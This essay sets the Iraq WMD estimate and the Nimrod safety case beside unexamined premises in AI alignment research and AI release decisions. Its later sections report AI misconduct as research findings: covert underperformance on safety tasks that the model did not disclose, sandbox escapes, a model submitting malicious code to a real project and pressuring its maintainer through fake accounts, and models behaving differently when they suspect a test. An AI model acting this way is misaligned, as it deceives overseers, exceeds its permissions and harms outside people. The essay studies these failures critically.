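The analysts reasoned that if Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made the chemicals to fill them. They wrote in the estimate that Iraq had begun producing mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX again. They chose those four because Iraq had made them before and could probably still do so. The agencies had seven reports of renewed production, but analysts did not consider these highly reliable and told the committee's staff they had relied mainly on the movements at al Musayyib.

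This second step was doubtful even if the first was right, because the trucks could have been moving old shells. Iraq had never accounted for some 550 artillery shells that it had filled with mustard agent before the Gulf War, and in 1998 UN inspectors judged that Iraq's mustard agent was still usable.

Finally, the agencies reasoned that if Iraq had been making chemical weapons recently, it must have more of them. In 2000 they had put the stockpile at 100 tons or less. In the estimate, they put it at a minimum of 100 tons and possibly as much as 500, "much of it added in the last year". The upper figure was roughly what Iraq had held in 1991.

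Nobody put numbers on these steps at the time. Suppose an analyst had given a 70% chance that the truck was there because of chemical weapons, a 60% chance that any such weapons were newly made, and a 50% chance that Iraq had made enough to multiply its stockpile. The chance that all three were true would have been 21%.

Three days after they finished the secret estimate, the agencies published an unclassified paper with nearly the same key judgments. The wording became firmer at each stage:

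| | Assessment of December 2000 | Secret estimate, 1 October 2002 | Public paper, 4 October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The agencies "believe" Iraq has chemical agents | Iraq has chemical weapons | Iraq has chemical weapons |
| Production | No sign of large-scale production since the Gulf War | The agencies "assess" that production has begun again | Production has begun again |
| Stockpile | 100 tons or less, in uncertain condition | Probably 100 to 500 tons, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |

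### How the doubts disappeared

Some of these changes had ordinary causes. The official in charge of the public paper had told its drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know whether the agencies would be named as its authors. The drafters removed "we judge" and "we assess", which turned judgments into statements of fact. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff that his reasons were purely stylistic, and that he thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear enough that these were assessments.

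Other doubts came up at a meeting but were left out of the estimate. The estimate said that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) proposed deleting "primarily", lost, and didn't think the point important enough for a dissenting footnote. A CIA analyst later said that the CIA's analysts didn't believe the word either. A State Department analyst thought the 500-ton figure was very poorly calculated, but he let it pass because the text gave it only as an upper limit. These decisions are understandable, since analysts can't footnote every word they doubt. But the chemical section went out with no dissents, and a reader would reasonably have concluded that no one disagreed with it.

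The agencies had little time to catch such things. They circulated a first draft on 23 September, spent one day discussing it together, and printed the final version on 1 October. They didn't send it to outside reviewers. The vice chairman of the council that produced it said outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

The WMD Commission found a related problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, whose articles and headlines were too short to convey doubts. A series of reports on one topic also seemed to confirm each other, even when they all came from the same source. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up, so the reports shared the same error, as with the informant in the arithmetic above.

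John McLaughlin, then acting head of the CIA, conceded that the key judgments lacked qualifications, but replied that anyone who read the whole estimate would find "ample material for serious debate" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). That is a fair defence of some parts. The estimate's main text mentions how little the agencies knew about the stockpile, and a footnote explains how they arrived at the range. The defence doesn't work for the truck. The drafters never made clear that the claims about production and the stockpile depended on it, so even the most careful reader could not have multiplied the probabilities of the steps.

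### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped into a compartment that contained a very hot duct. The duct had been there since about 1969, and the manufacturer had added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

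The Ministry of Defence had paid for a study that should have found this danger. The study was the Nimrod's safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

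The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to his executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it presented its work as complete in 2004. For many of these, it recommended only further work. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct.

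Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state, although the information was in its reports. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the signing took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

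The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate.

He found that most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. If a flaw has a 5% chance of destroying one of a fleet's aircraft in any given year, the fleet has only a 21% chance of going 30 years without such a loss, so a fleet that does so gives people good reason to doubt that the flaw is that dangerous. But the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling in flight, and by 2004 the permanent equipment for that was only about 15 years old. The chance of going 15 years without a loss is 46%. The aircraft were also older than they had been for most of those 30 years, and the RAF was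 using them more heavily.

Anyone who was certain that the aircraft was safe had no reason to read the reports. The water company's planners made the same mistake when they assumed the ground was firm and so saw no value in a survey.

### Missing from the text or ignored on file

A member of the public who read that Iraq had begun producing chemical weapons again could not have told, however carefully they read, that the words "we assess" had been left out. Even someone with the secret estimate could not have learned about the truck from it. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, the word "Open" was still next to H73 when the officials signed, and anyone at the meeting could have seen it by opening the report.

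A written doubt can also be lost among other doubts. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. If 40% of the entries are open, a busy official can't tell from the word "Open" which one might kill the crew. A longer report that preserves every doubt may therefore go unread. The estimate's drafters had the opposite problem. They had to fit a large subject into a few pages of key judgments, so they had good reason to cut words.

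### Political pressure and carelessness

A simpler explanation for the Iraq estimate is that the government wanted a reason for war and the analysts supplied one. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which interviewed more than 200 people, and the WMD Commission both found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. But according to Kerr, three Democratic senators on the committee thought officials had exerted pressure by making public claims before the estimate existed and by repeatedly sending analysts back to revise their work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the shift from earlier assessments to the estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it.

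The analysts' denials are weak evidence, since few people would admit to giving in to pressure, and motivated reasoning can influence people without their noticing. The DIA also changed its position within weeks. In September 2002 it wrote that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing chemical weapons, though it thought some production had probably resumed. It then agreed to the statement that production had begun.

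But the agencies had already written in 2000 that Iraq still had chemical weapons, and they had lacked sources in the country since 1998. Pressure in 2002 can't explain either fact. It could explain why the agencies became so much more certain that year, but so could the truck, which appeared at about the same time. The two inquiries don't show which explanation is right, and both may be. An official who wanted a firmer estimate could have got one more easily if the analysts already presumed that the weapons existed.

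In the Nimrod case, the charge of carelessness is true. Haddon-Cave blamed individuals at all three organisations and called the safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". The project team was also under great strain. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the aircraft. He thought this partly explained the leaders' failures but did not excuse them. An internal team had warned in 1998 that such a conflict between resources and demands threatened safety, but the warning was dismissed as "crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting about the team's report.

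The people who neglected these reports might have read them if they had expected to find something dangerous in them, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why they neglected these in particular. Such neglect wasn't unusual. An inquiry into a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had already heard that railway companies paid consultants to write safety cases mainly to satisfy regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the case was any good. Years after the Nimrod inquiry, the Military Aviation Authority still found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim of safety.

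### Had anyone set the question aside?

The Iraq estimate is a mixed case under the three-part test. The agencies had stopped trying to place sources in Iraq because it was difficult and risky, reasons that would have applied equally whether or not Iraq had weapons. But they kept studying Iraq's weapons, asking how many there were and where they were without adequately examining whether there were any.

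The second part is whether later decisions relied on the answer. Within the estimate, later judgments plainly did, since each judgment about chemical weapons used the one before it as a premise. It is less clear that the decision to go to war relied on the estimate. Vice President Dick Cheney had said that Iraq had these weapons before the estimate was finished, and Congress, not the administration, had asked for it. If the administration would have invaded anyway, its decision did not depend on the estimate's answer, though the decisions of some members of Congress may have.

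The case easily meets the third part. The evidence that came in was a truck with at least two possible uses. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, many analysts concluded that Iraq had fooled the inspectors.

The Nimrod hazard, H73, fits the test more closely. BAE Systems left it open because the company had planned the work badly and rushed it, which is not evidence that the duct was safe. The RAF went on flying the aircraft, and the project team rated the hazard "Tolerable" without an adequate study. In November 2004, while the team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning.

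However, the test applies differently to the managers at BAE Systems and the officials who signed. The managers knew they had left hazards open and concealed how many. The officials thought BAE Systems had answered the question, and had never set it aside themselves.

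## Open assumptions in alignment research

The officials who signed the Nimrod safety case could have sent an engineer to look at the hot duct. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, often have nothing comparable to inspect. Many of them worry most about systems far more capable than people, which nobody has built yet. If they wait for such a system before testing their ideas, the results may come too late to use, so they have to choose their work now based on claims that nobody can fully check.

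In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing and that he thought would fail for alignment. Two of them are that researchers can study the thing itself and that they can try again after a failure. Apollo engineers, for example, kept fixing the engines and seams that broke in tests until they held. Many fields manage without one of these advantages. Geologists can't watch the events they study, but they lose little by waiting for better evidence. Shimi argued that alignment researchers lack both advantages, because the dangerous systems don't exist yet and the first failure could be catastrophic.

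The other assumptions Shimi identified are that the forces a design must withstand have a known limit, that the future will on average resemble the present, that researchers can safely study a problem apart from its surroundings, and that a system reacts to interference in a simple way. The last fails for cancer cells, which may adapt to a drug that blocks one signalling pathway by using another. Shimi was worried about researchers who never considered whether the six assumptions hold, and he didn't ask his readers to agree that all of them fail.

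Since 2022, alignment researchers have had more to study. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and researchers have observed some of the behavior that earlier writers could only predict. But nobody can yet test a system that could take control away from people, so researchers still rely on assumptions about how evidence from today's systems applies to later ones.

### Faster progress now, slower progress later

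One such premise concerns overhangs, which are stocks of unused capacity that let AI capabilities jump when somebody supplies a missing ingredient. For example, if chips pile up while software lags, the next software advance can use all those chips at once. Some people have concluded that faster progress now is less dangerous than it looks, because it uses up capacity that would otherwise allow a sudden jump later.

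In an invented example, a system's capability score is the sum of its points for chips and its points for software. Both start at zero and gain one point a year. At a score of 10, systems are advanced enough for researchers to learn a lot from them about dangerous systems, and at 14 they are dangerous. If developers don't start on software until year 4, the software score then gains three points a year until it catches up with the chip score.

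| | Reaches 10 | Reaches 14 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts early | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| Software starts late | Year 5.5 | Year 7 | 1.5 years |
| Software starts early, and its success raises chip growth to 1.5 points a year | Year 4 | Year 5.6 | 1.6 years |
| Software starts late, and chip growth then rises to 2 points a year | Year 5.2 | Year 6 | 0.8 years |

With steady chip growth, an early start gives researchers an extra half-year with the systems they most need to study. If early success also attracts extra spending on chips, the gain shrinks to a tenth of a year, and systems reach a score of 10 a year and a half sooner. But if investors would have rushed into chips whenever the software took off, and faster the later it happened, the early start looks beneficial again. Much of the dispute is about which of these cases to compare.

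Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already discussed overhangs in 2008, as one consideration among many. By 2023 companies were using the idea to defend their plans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an earlier start would probably mean a slower transition, partly because the compute overhang would be smaller.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, accuses people of adopting this argument because it suited them and not revising it when the facts changed. In his account, they chose whichever ingredient of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other ingredient would stay scarce. Any one of these arguments might be sound. But if safety-minded people speed up software, investment and public understanding, each time on the grounds that something else will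 hold progress back, eventually there will be nothing left to slow it down.

Their fallback argument was that chips are hard to make. Ngo replies that AI has since redirected capital on a huge scale, accounting for 39% of the growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. He adds that many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips, so a chip shortage would not have slowed AI progress much. He remembers Altman arguing that faster work on algorithms would reduce the compute overhang, and then hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says the same of his own decision to join OpenAI.

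Paul Christiano, who led work on language models and alignment at OpenAI until 2021, made a more careful case in 2023. Suppose that speeding up one kind of work by a day now gives back *r* days later, when progress is slower than it would have been, and that one of those later days is worth *v* days now. The speed-up is then worth

*rv* − 1

in present days. For software that lets language models act as agents, Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He put *v* at about 2 for technical research, because researchers learn more from systems closer to the dangerous ones, and higher for policy. With *r* at 0.5 and *v* at 2, the benefit and the cost cancel out. With *v* still at 2, the result is −1 if *r* is 0 and +0.8 if *r* is 0.9. Christiano called himself ambivalent about the overall effect and strongly discouraged anyone from speeding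 up AI as a way to make it safer. He mainly used the argument to show that other work, such as publishing what AI systems can do, had a smaller cost than people feared.

Christiano had also anticipated part of Ngo's objection. If everything speeds up by a day, powerful AI arrives exactly a day sooner, so *r* has to average zero across all the ingredients. He thought it was positive for software and well below zero for chips. By his account, the overhang argument doesn't support speeding up everything, and it counts against building chip factories.

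In the comments on *What just happened?*, one defender of the overhang argument said everyone had always known that faster work would bring powerful AI sooner. The defender's claim was that progress would be slower at each level of capability, even if AI systems started improving their own software, because they would have fewer chips. The defender also conceded that impressive early systems might attract more investment in hardware. Another commenter answered that this self-improvement now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in spending on chips, which would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and disagreed with much of the post, wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

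An earlier post, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, discusses the related claim that pausing AI development would backfire. It distinguishes two ideas that can support this claim. One is that researchers will learn most from nearly superhuman systems. The other is that progress would rebound so fast after a pause that alignment would end up further behind than without one. For the second idea to be right, the indirect effect of the rebound must outweigh the direct effect of having more time. That can happen, but someone has to show that it would in this case.

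By the three-part test, it isn't clear that anyone set the question aside. Christiano returned to it more than once and gave numbers, and he later estimated that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Ngo thinks such retrospectives are too defensive, but they do address the question. Outsiders also can't tell whether decisions relied on the premise, because OpenAI cited it in public but might have pressed on without it. The third part is met, because no adequate evidence has arrived. Chip spending has soared, which weakens the argument, but settling the matter would require knowing how fast spending would have grown if the software had come later.

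The premise could be true even if Ngo is right about people's motives, since people can rationalise their way to a correct belief. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He objects that a group which accepts convenient arguments this easily can't be trusted to notice when one is wrong.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Another premise is that AI systems can do much of alignment research. People want this because safety researchers working at their old pace will fall behind if AI speeds up capabilities research. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those who have argued that alignment research needs help from AI.

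OpenAI made this an explicit plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced that the company would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and give the team working on it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year later, after both team leaders resigned. At Anthropic, Marks describes the plan as safely developing a series of systems, with people using each system's help and what they learned from it to make the next one safe.

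Marks's version works like a mathematical induction. Each system must not take over, and must be useful and honest enough to help people ensure that its successor meets the same conditions. The plan can fail at any handover. If each of ten handovers has a 95% chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ngo objects that people have no reliable measure of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan would seem to be working until it failed.

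Not every laboratory accepts this description of its plans. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. An employer still has to notice if capable staff produce work that only looks good, but nobody would describe her plan as "hire people and have them do the work". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, answered with a story about a charity that hires thousands of copies of one very fast worker, puts some of them in charge of hiring, and gradually loses the ability to tell whether its new staff share its aims. Shah replied that human employees also cheat and flatter, and that organisations cope, though imperfectly.

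The most thorough analysis is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In a talk at Anthropic the same year, he called this question basically the key one for solving alignment. His answer depends on how people can check the work. They can check some work by watching a number improve, such as how efficiently a model trains, and ordinary science by running experiments. He uses "conceptual research" to mean work that experiments and formal proofs do little to check, like much of philosophy. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

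Much alignment research is ordinary science, and Carlsmith expects companies to learn how to automate such work anyway, because automating biology and computer science would be profitable. He recommends automating this part of alignment research first and using the results to help with the conceptual part. The plan could still fail if the systems deliberately sabotage the work, or if people can't tell good work from bad or run out of time. He thinks it has a real chance of success.

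A commenter on the essay argued that a person can usually check an AI system's report that a paper has a conceptual gap, but can't check its report that nothing is missing. Someone replying under the essay's LessWrong copy added that companies can always check progress in capabilities against something like revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment research can rely only on fallible human judgement.

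*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automating alignment research could go badly even if the AI systems aren't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, and honest mistakes on these could add up to a convincing safety assessment of a dangerous system. A laboratory that had ruled out sabotage would still have to find out whether the research was any good.

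OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) provides the clearest evidence against simply relying on AI models as researchers. After staff noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

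However, reading a model's reasoning may be getting harder. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was deeply worried by the trend. He said that monitoring models' reasoning was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute.

An AI system's report that it found no flaw in a laboratory's safety measures is weak evidence unless the system would probably have found a flaw if one existed. The laboratory can estimate that probability by testing the system on tasks with known answers, but it can't do this with a new research question, because the answer isn't known yet.

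This premise fails the first part of the test because people inside and outside the laboratories are still studying it. OpenAI came closest to setting the question aside when it broke up its 2023 team, but it moved the remaining researchers to other groups, and the work continued. The premise at least partly meets the second part, since the plan Marks describes needs it to hold for one generation after another. On the third part, the evidence so far doesn't support relying on these systems without checking them.

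### Whether good behaviour carries over

Companies can train a model on only a tiny share of the situations in which it will be used. To release it, they have to assume that good behaviour carries over to at least some of the others. Early evidence for this came from OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were trained to follow instructions in 2022. Nearly all the training examples were in English, but the models also became better at following instructions in other languages.

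One explanation is that training selects a character as well as teaching particular responses. A language model has learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, and training it on helpful, honest answers may make it act like a helpful, honest person in general. In the discussion of Ngo's post, Marks reports that many people think effects like this are the main reason current systems behave as well as they do. The same mechanism can also cause harm. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

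*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of different ways to teach good behaviour to older Claude models. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas of its own. The training carried over even though advising someone else is quite different from resisting temptation oneself. Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

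The researchers also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. So a better score on that test could come from either a broad or a narrow change in behaviour, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. To find out whether the training carried over, the researchers needed a second measure that they hadn't trained the model on.

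The question "Does good behaviour carry over?" is too vague to answer, since the effects of one kind of training carried over and those of another didn't. A useful version would specify the kind of training, the new situation and how the model should behave in it.

Even a very good test result covers less than it seems to. A model that misbehaves 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without misbehaving, so a clean result can't comfortably rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation applies only to situations like those in the trials and gives no limit for other kinds. The trials are weaker evidence still if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Transformer reported that Apollo Research raised this worry about its own results for GPT-6 Astra.

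Tests least resemble the situations that matter most, because a system that can't take over has never had to choose whether to do so. Shah accepts that at some point a method developed on systems that couldn't take control must work on systems that could. He expects the gap between them to be much smaller than the one between today's models and superintelligence, because developers will have adjusted their methods to each generation on the way. Those adjustments would help if dangerous behaviour appears gradually, but much less if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to do anything else.

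In its general form, this premise also fails the first part of the test, since Anthropic was publishing new research on it in 2026. Companies clearly rely on some version of it, and the evidence supports a modest version in which certain kinds of training carry over to certain new situations. A planner who wrote "we have trained the model to behave well" and meant "in every situation" would be claiming far more than the evidence supports. Researchers have left the question open for systems able to take control, mainly because there is nothing yet to test, and that lack of tests isn't evidence either way about whether the training would carry over.

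### Google DeepMind's list of assumptions

Google DeepMind put its premises in writing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. Before describing any safety measures, it lists the core assumptions behind them and argues for each:

- Developers will go on building AI in broadly the current way, by training large neural networks with more and more computing power.
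- AI capabilities won't stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI systems may speed up AI research, which would produce better systems, which would speed it up further.
- Capabilities won't make large jumps if the computing power and research effort behind them increase gradually.

The paper connects these assumptions to the plan. Capabilities may pass the human level, so people can't supervise alone, and the plan uses AI to help them. Because powerful systems may come soon, the plan favours measures developers can add to their current methods. And because capabilities should improve without sudden jumps, researchers can test the plan on each new generation of systems and find where it is wrong.

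That last assumption matters to the overhang dispute because it limits how much capabilities can jump for a given increase in computing power and research. Capabilities could still grow quickly from month to month, since AI might speed up the research itself. But a large overhang would violate the assumption, because a little extra work on software could then produce a great leap. Someone who believes in a large overhang therefore has a specific reason to doubt DeepMind's plan, and can dispute the assumption directly because the plan states it.

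The paper also states that it leaves two topics to future work: "goal drift", in which a system's aims change over time, and new risks from superintelligence. When a critic asked Shah for a fuller plan for superintelligence, Shah replied that he wouldn't expect to have one in that sense. His approach was to keep forecasting the risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. The critic thought this was too vague for such an important project. The paper is certainly incomplete, but anyone who reads it can see what it leaves out.

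By the three-part test, DeepMind has set those questions aside without treating them as settled. It would be treating them as settled if it built a system to which the questions applied and relied on the 2025 plan to keep that system safe. Listing the assumptions is no evidence that they are right, but some of them imply predictions. If a new model were far more capable than the increase in computing power and research behind it would suggest, DeepMind's researchers would know which assumption had failed and which parts of the plan depended on it.

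## Unanswered questions in AI companies' release decisions

Google DeepMind's researchers can keep revising their list of assumptions for years, but a company with a newly trained model has to decide much sooner whether to release it, and it relies heavily on tests. The invented laboratory dropped the question of whether a system that passes its safety tests will also behave well with customers, but real companies face that question at every release. It has become harder to answer because the newest models often detect that they are being tested.

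### From a framework to a rating

Large AI companies make release decisions under safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do once a model has them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers four dangers:

- A model could help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
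- It could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones.
- It could carry out sabotage, if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems.
- It could automate research in fields such as AI itself.

Each danger has a threshold. Anthropic will consider the last threshold crossed if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

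Before a release, staff test the model for these capabilities and observe how it behaves in simulated situations. They publish the results in a system card, a long technical report on that model. According to *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of one such card, Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and must discuss how a significantly more capable model affects the most recent report. A Risk Report gives an overall rating, such as "low", based on the test results and the company's safeguards. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model.

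Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models. One is that severe misalignment affecting nearly everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its assessment of the current ones. It thinks it "somewhat likely" that its other defences would still prevent a catastrophe if this claim were wrong.

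If models behave better when they recognise a test, several of these supports weaken together. The assessment of current models depends largely on tests, and so does some of what Anthropic knows about earlier models, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### How much a recognised test can show

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model may write that it suspects a test, or the suspicion may show only in its network's internal activity. The problem was public by October 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. The model had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

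Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is well behaved if a badly behaved model could recognise the test. To take invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave badly in real use. A well-behaved model always passes her test. A badly behaved one always passes if it recognises the test, but passes only 20% of the time if it takes the situation to be real. If a badly behaved model never recognises tests, a pass lowers her estimate to about 2%. If it recognises half of them, a pass lowers her estimate only to about 6%. If it recognises 96% of them, her estimate stays at about 10%, so the pass gives her almost no information.

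But if recognising a test doesn't change how the model behaves, a pass lowers her credence to 0.02 however many tests it recognises. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour. Companies and outside testers have published a good deal about how often models recognise tests, but much less about the effect on behaviour.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

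On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low.

Some of Anthropic's test results for Mythos 5.2 were very good. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything else (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

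Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness. An investigator with tools for reading a network's internal activity reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in simulated situations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

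The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%, because a model that considers this possibility but dismisses it, or believes it is being tested but acts no differently, would not reach 6 on Anthropic's scale.

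The sandbox results are somewhat reassuring. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.2 despite a lower awareness score, so Mythos 5.2's extra awareness probably doesn't explain its good result. Awareness that both models share could still explain it.

### What suspicion does to behaviour

cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure how often its models recognise tests, but objects that its latest system card gives little or no estimate of how this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. Researchers have a method for estimating the effect. They can suppress the activity in a network that corresponds to being in a test and see whether the model then acts differently. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model behaved slightly worse. With Claude Opus 4.7, shortly afterwards, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

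A small outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large for the newest model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made hardly any difference, with corresponding rates of 57% and 53%.

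peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the one added sentence that had looked most revealing in earlier experiments. The sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, which would lower the rate even in a model that had no views about being tested. And in a separate task from an ordinary benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to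 accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the case that it would have left its targets alone if it had known they were real. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

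Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often mentioned that they might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Both organisations had access to the same models and looked at the same kind of result, so their disagreement shows that the question was still open a few weeks before Mythos 5.2 came out.

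### Whether the doubt reaches the rating

Anthropic has stated this doubt prominently. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, describes evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". The August Risk Report gives it a separate heading among the limitations. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because the model more often suspects that it is being tested.

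| | Anthropic's wording or finding on evaluation awareness | Rated risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, system card for Mythos 5 | "significant, and not always verbalized" | Very low |
| August Risk Report and September system card | "may be more prevalent than we believe" | Low |
| November 2026, system card for Mythos 5.2 | Shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts | Low |

Anthropic changed the rating once, in September, when it said it now considered the risk low "rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Uncertainty can therefore affect the rating, but the rating stayed the same when the awareness score rose in November.

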